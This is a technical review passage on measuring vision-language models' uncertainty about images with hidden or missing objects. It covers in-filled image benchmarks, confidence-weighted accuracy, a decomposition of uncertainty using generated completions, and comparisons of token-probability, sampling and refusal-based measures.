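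It is unclear how much the realism of the fill matters. *Semantic Flip* (2026) trained a small classifier to reject unanswerable questions about videos of indoor scenes. For some training examples, the relevant object was removed from the video and replaced with either in-filling or grey. With in-filling, the classifier rejected 91% of unanswerable questions, compared with 78% with grey, but it also rejected more answerable ones (55% compared with 47%). Its average accuracy on the two kinds of question was 68% with in-filling and 66% with grey, a difference well within sampling error for 380 questions. Most of the benefit of training also came from altered questions, so the choice of fill could have only a small effect.

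### How CertainlyUncertain makes its image pairs

Chandu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Certainly Uncertain*, used in-filling to build a large set of matched pairs. They started with VQAv2, a collection of everyday photographs with questions and answers, and processed each example in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the question and answer and names the object on which the answer depends. If the question is "What is the color of the car?" and the answer is "red", it names the red car. It skips questions about the whole scene.
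2. Grounded-SAM, a system that finds objects from a text description, outlines the object. The pipeline widens the outline slightly, presumably to catch the object's edges.
3. LaMa, an in-filling network, replaces the outlined area with background.
4. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, compares the two pictures and writes a new question that is answerable only from the original. Its instructions rule out yes/no questions and favour questions about an object's properties over questions about its presence.

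This gave about 30,000 examples, 24,000 for training and 6,000 for testing. Another 53,000 training examples came from GQA, a data set that lists the objects in each photograph. For these, the researchers removed every object with the relevant label, kept the existing question, and replaced the answer with a phrase such as "I don't know" or "I don't see any [object]".

The complete set, CertainlyUncertain, has about 178,000 questions, of which 81,300 come from these image pairs. The rest use unaltered photographs. The unanswerable questions in this group need outside knowledge, are too complex, are about the future or are ambiguous.

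Any step of the pipeline can go wrong. For example, Grounded-SAM may outline the wrong object, or LaMa may fail to remove the right one. One of the researchers therefore checked the 6,000 test examples and discarded about 1,200, leaving 2,300 questions about altered images and 2,500 about originals. The training examples had no such check, so perhaps a fifth of those from VQAv2 are also faulty.

Chandu and colleagues also tried removing a random object instead of the relevant one, which leaves the question answerable. They report that performance "did not fluctuate significantly", but give no figures and do not name the models. The result suggests that in-filling alone does not confuse models much. They left these control images out of the data set, so every in-filled image in it comes with an unanswerable question. A model trained on the set could learn to say "I don't know" whenever it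 detects in-filling.

Chandu and colleagues describe the in-filled category, "extraneous", in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, the image lacks necessary details, but in the later definition it contains irrelevant things that a model must identify and disregard. The pipeline matches only the first description. They count the category as epistemic uncertainty, although whether missing evidence belongs there depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined.

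### Confidence-weighted accuracy

Chandu and colleagues wanted one number that reflects both how often a model is right and how confident it is. Let $s$ be the mark for an answer, which is 0, 0.5 or 1, and $P$ the model's confidence in it. The answer's score is

$$\begin{cases} s\,P & \text{if } s > 0\\ -P & \text{if } s = 0 \end{cases}$$

and confidence-weighted accuracy is the average score. A language model assigns the mark by comparing the answer with a reference, and treats all refusals as "I don't know". To get $P$, the researchers ask the VLM whether its own answer is correct. They then divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

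Suppose a model answers "metal" for both images of the spoon pair, with a confidence of 0.9 for the original and 0.8 for the in-filled copy. The scores are 0.9 and −0.8, so the average is 0.05 even though half the answers are right. If the confidence in the wrong answer were 0.3, the average would be 0.30. If the model answered "I don't see a spoon" for the copy with a confidence of 0.2, the average would be 0.55.

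Confidence-weighted accuracy does not reward calibrated confidence, however. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of $P$ scores $0.6P - 0.4P = 0.2P$ on average. A calibrated confidence of 0.6 therefore scores 0.12, while a confidence of 1 scores 0.20. When the chance of being right is below 50%, a confidence of zero gives the highest average score. Proper scoring rules such as log-loss don't have this problem. Chandu and colleagues found that confidence-weighted accuracy tended to be higher when ECE was lower across variants of their models, but a model can score highly without being calibrated.

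### Results for the original models

In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Chandu and colleagues tested seven VLMs before any fine-tuning on the new data. These are the averages for the three categories they call epistemic:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence-weighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.7 | −1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.1 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 53.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 64.2 | 11.9 |
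| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 66.9 | 28.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 71.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4V | 78.6 | – |

The other two categories cover questions that need outside knowledge and questions that are too complex. Chandu and colleagues give separate scores for the in-filled category only in a chart, but they describe it as the hardest of the three, so accuracy on it should be lower than in the table. GPT-4V did not do especially well even though it had written the in-filled questions. It was tested on only 100 questions per category, and its confidence was not available.

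Confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the weaker models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the penalties for wrong answers slightly exceeded the credit for right ones.

Chandu and colleagues report that models were often too confident when they answered unanswerable questions and much less confident when they admitted not knowing. Qwen-VL-Chat had an ECE of 0.79 on the unanswerable questions across all five categories. Overconfidence alone could produce that value only if at least 79% of its answers were wrong, but its other scores imply that it correctly identified about half or more of these questions as unanswerable, so it must also have had low confidence in many of its correct refusals.

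In one example, Qwen-VL-Chat was asked what the cat was sniffing in a picture without a cat. It correctly answered that there was no cat, but its confidence in this answer was 0.02. (The paper lists the accuracy as 0, apparently by mistake, since the accompanying note calls the answer correct.) Its confidence was 0.89 when it claimed that a mosaic consisted of 250,000 tiles, though it should have answered that it didn't know. The way the model was asked for its confidence may explain part of this difference. "There is no cat" rejects the question, so a model might answer "no" when asked whether that answer is correct.

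### Newer models and missing parts

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested nine VLMs released that year on 452 pairs of photographs. In each pair, the altered copy lacks one part that the object needs in order to work, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle. The model had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. These are the results for four of the models and for people:

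| | Correct on originals (%) | Correct on altered copies (%) | Called the missing part clearly visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 | 23.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 | 35.6 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2 | 39.6 | 57.1 |
| Human annotators | 100.0 | 97.6 | 0.0 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same annotators' answers to decide which images needed re-editing. The gap between humans and models is still large, and all nine models failed on 73 of the altered copies. Naming the part in the question might have suggested that it was there, so the researchers also asked five models to list every visible part. The ranking stayed the same. The three-way question measures whether a model detects that the part is missing, but not how confident the model is.

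In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), showing the model both images often improved answers about counts and layouts but tended to worsen answers about whether an object exists.

### How in-filling can fail

An in-filled picture may still contain clues to the missing object, such as a person's shadow or a dog's leash. The system in *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses a VLM to identify what else would look out of place, then removes those things too. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), annotators compared original and edited frames side by side and rated how well each of three methods removed the object and its visual effects, and how well it preserved the rest of the picture.

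Context can give the answer away even without such leftovers. Chandu and colleagues' instructions exclude a question about what a woman is standing on, because the rest of the picture makes it clear that it is the floor. Context can also mislead a model. *ReactBench* (2026) found models that reported removed objects as present, and traced these errors to a visible part that usually belongs with the object, an activity that normally involves it, or the scene as a whole. Guessing from such clues would be sensible if a grey mask covered the object, but it is a mistake when the picture shows an empty space.

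One way to deal with leftover clues is to keep only pairs in which the model stops finding the object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied this filter with three models and kept 2,248 of 6,403 objects. Some of the others were probably discarded because a model had missed them in the original photograph, not because of leftover clues. The filter suits the paper's study of how models locate objects, but in a calibration test it would discard the pairs on which a model fails.

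In-filling can also leave visible traces. Fills from *ReState* (2026), a removal method, look plausible at normal size but softer than the real background under magnification. Large objects are particularly difficult because removing them can make the in-filling model invent content, so *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) discarded any mask covering more than 30% of the image.

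Removing an object can leave traces far from where it was. Luo, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered copies from originals using a VLM's features for one small region. The AUROC was 0.73 whether the region contained the removed part or was far from it. Generative editors had re-rendered 64% of the copies, often at a different resolution from the original.

Removing an object can also create a new definite answer. Chandu and colleagues' instructions for GPT-4V treat "Nothing" as a form of "I don't know". But if a man is clearly not wearing a hat, "Nothing" is the correct answer to "What is on the man's head?", and a good model should be sure of it. In the spoon example, a model could go from 0.95 confidence in "metal" to 0.95 confidence in "there is no spoon" and be well calibrated both times. Only its confidence in the original answer has to fall. A test that requires overall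 uncertainty to rise would wrongly fail this model.

Some researchers avoid these problems by using images in which the evidence is naturally missing. He and Chen wrote 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable, and removed questions whose wording revealed that they were unanswerable. Classifiers that saw only the image or only the question then did no better than chance. But without an altered copy of each photograph, researchers cannot compare how the same model responds with and without the evidence. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) uses videos that show the scene but not the answer, and allows some controlled comparison by changing either the question or the video for the same test item.

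## Sampling many in-fillings to separate kinds of uncertainty

When a grey box hides part of a photograph, a model should usually become less confident, but how much less depends on what the box might be hiding. We can estimate this by having a generative model fill the gap several times with different plausible content, then running the classifier on each completed picture. If the classifier gives the same answer for all of them, the hidden part makes no difference to the answer, but if its answers vary, uncovering that part would probably help.

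Each completion is a guess at what is really behind the mask, whereas the in-filling in CertainlyUncertain replaces an object with background so that a question no longer has an answer. Suppose a handle sticks out from under the mask. The completions might show a metal spoon, a wooden one and a plastic one. Since the material varies but every completion shows a spoon, the mask creates doubt about what the spoon is made of but not about whether there is one.

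The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a missing patch has no single correct in-filling, and that the plausible ones can be very different. Sampling only one in-filling can't show this variation.

Several completions also give an estimate of the right confidence for the masked image. Write $x$ for the masked image and $z$ for a complete image that fits it. The probability of class $y$ is then an average over everything the mask could hide:

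$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid z)$$

If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on three completions and 0.1 on two, the average is 0.58. If it gives "cat" 0.95 on the masked image itself, it is overconfident by 0.37, assuming that the completions are representative and that the classifier is calibrated on complete images. Vashurin and colleagues used completions for a related purpose, to find out where a model's uncertainty comes from.

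### Three sources of uncertainty

The main measure of uncertainty in their experiments is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one class and 0.69 nats when it splits the probability evenly between two. Entropy is also the expected log-loss of a model whose probabilities are exactly right.

Let $p_z$ be the correct class probabilities given the complete image $z$, and $p$ the correct probabilities given only the masked image. By the formula above, $p$ is the average of $p_z$ over the possible complete images. If a model outputs probabilities $q$ for the masked image, its expected log-loss is $H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. A better model could avoid only the KL divergence.

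$H(p)$ can be split further. The KL divergence between $p_z$ and $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, p) = -H(p_z) - \sum_y p_z(y)\log p(y)$$

Averaging over $z$ turns $p_z$ in the last sum into $p$, so the last term becomes $H(p)$. Rearranging gives $H(p)$ as the sum of two averages, and the model's expected log-loss becomes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[H(p_z)]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, p)]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

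Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the doubt an ideal observer would still have after seeing the complete image. Specification uncertainty, which is never negative, is how much removing the mask would reduce that observer's expected loss. Epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss that results from the model not being an ideal observer.

Removing the mask eliminates specification uncertainty, and a better model has less epistemic uncertainty. Neither reduces residual aleatoric uncertainty, so a model can avoid the resulting risk of error only by abstaining.

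Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real photographs, so Vashurin and colleagues estimate the three parts from $K$ completions and an ensemble of $M$ models. Let $q_{km}$ be the probabilities that model $m$ gives for completion $k$, $q_m$ the average of these over the completions, and $q$ the average over the models as well. Then

$$H(q) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m,k}H(q_{km})}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(q_m) - \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m,k}H(q_{km})}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{H(q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(q_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

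The estimate of specification uncertainty measures how much each model's predictions vary between completions, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty measures how much the models disagree with each other. Disagreement is only a proxy for the distance from the correct probabilities, so if all the models make the same mistake, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives cat and dog probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for three of the five completions from before and (0.1, 0.9) for the other two. The average prediction is (0.58, 0.42), which has an entropy of 0.680 nats. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, which is the residual aleatoric part. The remaining 0.355 nats is specification uncertainty. Uncovering the image should, on average, remove this part, which is more than half of the total uncertainty.

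You could not tell this from the confidence of 0.58 alone. If all five completions had given (0.58, 0.42), the total uncertainty would still be 0.68, but all of it would be residual. The mask would be hiding nothing relevant, so the remedy would be to abstain rather than ask for a better picture.

Epistemic uncertainty is zero here because there is only one model. Adding a second model that gives (0.1, 0.9) for every completion makes the two models' average (0.34, 0.66), with an entropy of 0.641 nats. The residual part is still 0.325 because every individual prediction is a 90/10 split. Specification uncertainty falls to 0.178 because the second model's prediction doesn't vary with the completion, and the disagreement between the models adds 0.138 of epistemic uncertainty.

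### Telling large masks from small ones

Vashurin and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers. They took 499 ImageNet photographs and covered 10%, 50% or 100% of the rectangle around the main object with grey. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that accepts images, was given only the masked picture and proposed up to five different kinds of content that might be behind the mask, with a probability for each. The researchers drew five proposals at random according to these probabilities, with repeats allowed. Luna wrote a caption for each draw, and the image generator FLUX.2 Klein generated one completion from each caption, changing only the masked pixels.

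The researchers then ran twenty ResNet-50 classifiers on all 7,485 completions. They had trained each classifier from scratch on a different random resample of the ImageNet training images, so that they could use the classifiers' disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

The second experiment used four small open VLMs: Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma 4, Phi-4-multimodal and MiniCPM-o. They answered questions about 500 everyday photographs, each with a randomly placed grey square covering 10% or 30% of the picture. They also named the object in ImageNet photographs with 10% or 30% of the object's bounding box covered. For the everyday photographs, an earlier FLUX model filled the gaps using the same general prompt every time, without captions from a language model. Each VLM gave ten answers per completion, and the researchers grouped answers with the same meaning to calculate semantic entropy.

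For both experiments, they measured how well each score separated pictures with a larger mask from the same pictures with a 10% mask. The table gives the AUROC:

| Score | Classifiers, 50% against 10% | Classifiers, 100% against 10% | VLMs, everyday photographs, 30% against 10% | VLMs, ImageNet, 30% against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
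| Epistemic | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Specification uncertainty ranked first in every column. Its advantage over total uncertainty was large for the 50% masks and small for the 100% masks, which make classifiers more uncertain in every respect.

The VLM scores are lower partly because the task is harder. A random square often misses the part of the picture that matters, so a 30% mask may hide no more relevant evidence than a 10% mask. The VLMs' total uncertainty about the masked pictures, without any completions, distinguished the two mask sizes with an AUROC of only 0.53 for everyday photographs and 0.58 for ImageNet. Total uncertainty rose as the ImageNet masks grew, but its aleatoric and epistemic parts rose in roughly the same proportion, so the increase did not indicate that missing evidence was the cause.

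The method also works with a single VLM instead of an ensemble, but it then can't estimate epistemic uncertainty. Each VLM's specification uncertainty had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.65, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for its total uncertainty over the completions.

These results are weaker evidence than they might appear. With a larger mask, the generator paints more of the picture, so the completions differ more from each other, and a classifier may respond to differences unrelated to the hidden evidence. A mask of the same size beside the object would have been a useful control in the classifier experiment, as it was in Muhamath's. An AUROC also can't show whether an estimate such as 0.36 nats is correct for a particular picture.

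### Errors and unfamiliar images

Specification uncertainty is less useful for predicting whether a model's answer is wrong. The next table shows how well the classifier scores detected errors on the masked photographs, and how well they told ordinary ImageNet photographs from the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions on which Perez-Lebel and colleagues had found substantial grouping loss. The figures are again AUROCs, at the three mask sizes:

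| Score | Errors, 10% / 50% / 100% | Unfamiliar images, 10% / 50% / 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.76 / 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.65 / 0.58 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.86 / 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.81 / 0.46 |
| Epistemic | 0.85 / 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.81 / 0.64 |
| Total | 0.86 / 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.81 / 0.49 |

Total uncertainty was the best predictor of errors at every mask size, though only slightly at 10%, as one would expect given that a model can be wrong for any of the three reasons. The same was true for the VLMs, where total uncertainty detected errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.60 to 0.73 for specification uncertainty. Total uncertainty measured directly on the masked pictures, without the completions, did about as well (0.73 to 0.83). Generating five extra images therefore adds little for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, but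 it is useful when they can ask for a better picture.

Researchers usually expect epistemic uncertainty to be highest on images unlike the training data. With small and medium masks, epistemic uncertainty detected such images well, but no better than residual aleatoric or total uncertainty. With full masks, it was the best of the four scores, though its AUROC of 0.64 is weak.

Vashurin and colleagues offer two explanations. First, networks in an ensemble do not always disagree on unfamiliar images and may instead all give similarly flat probabilities. Second, a photograph with a large grey box is also unfamiliar, so the comparison is between two kinds of unusual image.

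The masks probably contributed too. On ordinary photographs, a full mask covered the entire object. The renditions had no marked objects, so the researchers covered a random square of the same average area, about half the picture, which may often have left much of the object visible. That would make the ordinary photographs harder and explain why residual aleatoric uncertainty fell slightly below chance, at 0.46.

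Unfamiliar images may also be the wrong test of epistemic scores. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that the common scores estimate excess error, which is how much worse a model does than the best possible predictor. A classifier that easily recognises a painted rabbit has little excess error on it, however unusual the painting is. The paper therefore evaluates the scores by how well they identify excess error. This matches the derivation above, where epistemic uncertainty is the loss that a better model could avoid.

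### What to call missing information

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty caused by a hidden part of the input is aleatoric or epistemic. Chandu and colleagues call it epistemic, because more information would reduce it. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) use nearly the opposite terms in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*.

Working with text, Hou and colleagues have a language model write several clarifications of a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", each naming a different country, and then compare the model's answers. They call disagreement between the answers to different clarifications aleatoric, because no amount of training would reveal which country the user meant. They treat the uncertainty that remains after clarification as epistemic.

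The usual method is instead to keep the input fixed, compare several models, and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues varied the input because training several large language models is too expensive. They acknowledge that their use of "epistemic" departs from the traditional definition, and that they assume ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, kept these names and extended the split from entropy to any concave measure of uncertainty.

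For a single model, this is the same calculation as the one Vashurin and colleagues use. In the worked example, both methods divide 0.68 nats into 0.36 and 0.33. Only the names differ:

| Source of the doubt | Chandu and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Vashurin and colleagues | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the input is missing or unclear | Epistemic if details are missing, aleatoric if the question is ambiguous | Aleatoric | Specification, a part of aleatoric | Supply the missing part |
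| The complete input still allows several answers | Aleatoric | Included in epistemic | Residual aleatoric | None, so abstain |
| The model has not learned enough | Epistemic | Epistemic | Epistemic | Improve the model |

The right confidence for the masked picture is 0.58 whatever the uncertainty is called, but the name can affect what people do about it. Chandu and colleagues list more information, better data and a better model as remedies for epistemic uncertainty. Only more information helps when a box hides the spoon. A developer who reads "epistemic" in the usual sense might collect more training photographs of spoons, which would not show what the hidden spoon is made of.

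The names used by Hou and colleagues avoid that mistake. Hou and colleagues advise users to rewrite the question when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and to give the model more knowledge when epistemic uncertainty is high. Vashurin and colleagues point out that the second piece of advice can fail. Suppose the model in the worked example is perfect, and one in ten of the complete pictures that look like cats really shows a dog. The 0.33 nats then remain even though the model has nothing left to learn. Someone who called them epistemic would try to improve a perfect model. The name "epistemic" is accurate only if the complete input always determines the answer.

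Vashurin and colleagues count uncertainty from missing input as aleatoric until someone reveals that input, because aleatoric uncertainty is relative to a given input. With only the masked picture, no model can do better than $H(p)$, so all of $H(p)$ is aleatoric.

The definition is consistent, but the estimates do not follow it exactly. A poorly trained classifier might give 60/40 for a perfectly clear cat in every completion. The method would count that uncertainty as residual aleatoric, although better training would remove it. With a single model the epistemic estimate is always zero, which, as Vashurin and colleagues say, means only that one model cannot express this kind of uncertainty. Since most ImageNet photographs show a clear object, much of the residual aleatoric uncertainty they measured was probably epistemic, which would help explain why it predicted errors so well. Hou and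 colleagues' name for the remainder may therefore be more accurate for clear photographs than the theory suggests.

Others doubt that two categories are enough. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more quantities than two words can distinguish, and that this leads them to design and evaluate methods on a weak basis. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose only two models still fit the data, and they assign probability 1 to opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of plausible models.

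Kirchhof and colleagues propose treating underspecification as a separate kind of uncertainty, particularly for chatbots, which can ask the user a question. A chatbot's uncertainty about an unclear request looks irreducible, but asking for clarification can reduce it. The same is true of uncertainty about a photograph that someone can retake. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes an older view from engineering, by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

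The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are also hard to rely on in practice. The same article describes a comparison of twelve methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so they measured almost the same thing. The results for unfamiliar images with small masks are consistent with this, since residual aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both had an AUROC of 0.86. Specification uncertainty behaved differently from both, so adding it is more useful than dividing the same score in another way.

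### How much depends on the generator

A collection of masked images with their correct labels cannot show how much of the uncertainty comes from the mask. As the worked example showed, the same 58/42 probabilities can occur with high specification uncertainty or with none. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that any method of separating out the mask's contribution needs a model of what might be hidden, and that their estimates depend on what is plausible under that model.

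If the generator's completions are too similar, the method underestimates specification uncertainty. Suppose the three-to-two split between cat and dog completions is correct, but the generator always paints a cat. The classifier then gives (0.9, 0.1) every time, so the estimated specification uncertainty is zero instead of 0.36 nats, and the recommended confidence is 0.9 instead of 0.58. The method overestimates specification uncertainty if the visible part of the picture leaves no doubt that the animal is a cat, but the generator paints a dog in two of the five completions. The estimate is then 0.36 nats when it should be zero.

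The number of completions also affects the estimate. If one in ten plausible completions shows a dog and the rest show a cat, the true specification uncertainty is 0.15 nats, but five random completions will all show a cat 59% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Five completions also can't give an estimate above $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats. If a mask hides an object that could equally well belong to any of 100 classes, and the complete picture would settle which one, the true value is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. The estimates for fully masked objects could therefore be much too low.

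Many fast image generators are distilled, meaning trained to imitate a slower generator in fewer steps. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, found that distilled generators often turn different starting noise into similar pictures. They raised a measure of diversity by 48% by adjusting only the first step of a distilled version of FLUX.1. Vashurin and colleagues used the undistilled version of FLUX.2 Klein for their classifier experiment. Its output is more varied than the distilled version's, according to Replicate's *FLUX.2 Klein 9B Base*.

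A generator can produce varied completions but in the wrong proportions. In the classifier experiment, the proportions depended on the probabilities that Luna assigned to its own proposals. Vashurin and colleagues point out that specification uncertainty was the best detector of missing information with every generator they tried, including the one that used a single fixed prompt. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a particular generator, but not much evidence that the estimates are the right size, because a generator whose completions are always too similar can still produce more variation for large masks than for small ones.

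Completions also do not make up for the missing evidence. In a text version of the experiment, deleting the sentences that contained the answer to a question lowered the four-model ensemble's accuracy from 92% to 36%. Averaging over five generated guesses at the missing text raised it only to 47%.

Raj and Esha (2026), in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, show how to test whether completions vary by the right amount. They used a diffusion model to generate 1,000 images of the energy that particle collisions deposit in a detector, and hid a square in each image. They then used the same model to fill each square 50 times with each of several in-filling methods. Because the hidden content comes from the same model as the completions, it should be statistically indistinguishable from them if the method is perfect. For example, a range that contains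 90% of the completed values should contain the true value 90% of the time. Raj and Esha note that two methods can be equally accurate on average and still differ substantially in their uncertainty.

This test requires images from a known generator, so passing it does not guarantee that the completions of real photographs are representative. With real photographs, one can at least check whether the average prediction over the completions is calibrated against the original labels. Good calibration would support the estimate of total uncertainty, but the split between specification and residual uncertainty could still be wrong.

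## What vision-language models report about uncertain images

Researchers can estimate a generative VLM's uncertainty about an image from the probabilities of the words in its answer, how much several sampled answers vary, the confidence percentage it states, or whether it abstains. In most comparisons, word probabilities and sampled answers separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages do. Letting the model abstain helps a great deal on everyday photographs. But all four measures become unreliable on images the model cannot interpret well, where people need them most.

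### Probabilities of the answer's words

A VLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers can record the probability $p_t$ of the one it chose. They then have to combine the values for all $T$ tokens, usually as a product or a mean:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

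Suppose a model answers "The spoon is made of metal", with a probability of 0.5 for "metal" and 0.99 for each of the other five words. The product of these probabilities is 0.48, close to the model's confidence about the material. Their mean is 0.91, because most of the words repeat the question and are easy to predict. But the product falls as answers get longer, and both measures mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. For example, a model that is certain an image shows a sofa may still split its probability evenly between "sofa" and "couch".

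Using only the probability of the chosen letter avoids most of these problems on multiple-choice questions. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, compared eight uncertainty measures on 12 VLMs, using 1,680 questions about medical images. The letter's probability was among the best measures for detecting wrong answers in 11 of the 12 models. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model from 2025, it had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for an average over the whole response. But for the weakest model, its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

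The type of image mattered more than the choice of measure. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of questions about MRI scans correctly, and its uncertainty scores were most reliable on those scans. It answered only 32% correctly for microscope images of tissue, where its ECE was about 40% and no measure had an AUROC clearly above 0.60.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in two small open models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models identified dishes in food photographs from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways that imitate problems with phone cameras, at three strengths each, and used 100 photographs per condition. These are some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, with the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones:

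| Condition | Wrong answers (%) | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions, but in three of them, including clean photographs, the model made only about one mistake. The conditions with seven to 13 mistakes are better evidence, and they show a difference in the same direction. SmolVLM's token probabilities were less useful. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and in several conditions the margin of error included 0.5, which is chance level.

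In strong low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell to 22%, about what random guessing would give with four options. Its few correct answers were presumably lucky, so even a perfect confidence measure could not have picked them out, and low AUROCs are expected. The failure is in the level of confidence, which should have fallen to about 0.25. Compared with clean photographs, accuracy dropped by 77 percentage points but mean token probability by only six.

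### Agreement among sampled answers

Some closed models do not provide token probabilities. Researchers can still sample several answers and calculate their semantic entropy, which is the entropy of $w_k$, the share of answers with meaning $k$.

Suppose ten answers to "What is she holding?" include "pouch" six times, "bag" three times and "pocket" once. The semantic entropy is then 0.90 nats. If all ten answers are "pouch", it is zero.

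Low entropy means only that the model gives the same answer each time. A model that answers "I can't tell" ten times also has an entropy of zero, so the measure counts an explicit statement of doubt as certainty. This matters for the models released in 2026, which often refuse to answer questions about poor photographs.

For VLM-UQBench, Wang and colleagues collected photographs that blind people had taken to ask questions about. They compared 150 pictures with problems such as blur, bad lighting or an obstructed view with 150 clear ones. The table shows how often four models from 2026 refused to answer, and how well two scores separated the poor pictures from the clear ones:

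| Model | Refusals, poor / clear pictures (%) | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71 / 3 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63 / 3 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51 / 1 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 / 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Answer length outperformed semantic entropy for three of the four models, probably because a refusal such as "The label is too blurry to read" is longer than an answer such as "Tomato soup". After controlling for length, the best sampling-based score had an AUROC of 0.67 for Gemma 4 12B and only 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This correction may be too strict, since refusing to read a blurred label is a sensible response to uncertainty. The exception was InternVL3.5-8B, a 2025 model that refused only 8% of the poor pictures. Its answer length had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, while the best sampling-based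 score reached 0.85 after the correction.

Uncertainty measured from sampled answers does rise when the ambiguity is indisputable. Wang and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and edited the questions so that several objects fitted the description. With Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of cases in which uncertainty rose was 28 percentage points higher after these edits than after edits that left the answer unchanged.

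However, a rise in uncertainty predicted new mistakes poorly. Wang and colleagues looked for questions that a model answered correctly before a change to the image or wording but incorrectly afterwards. The rise in uncertainty separated these from the other questions with a median AUROC of only 0.60. Uncertainty measured only after the change did better, at 0.69.

### Why repeated answers can hide doubt about an image

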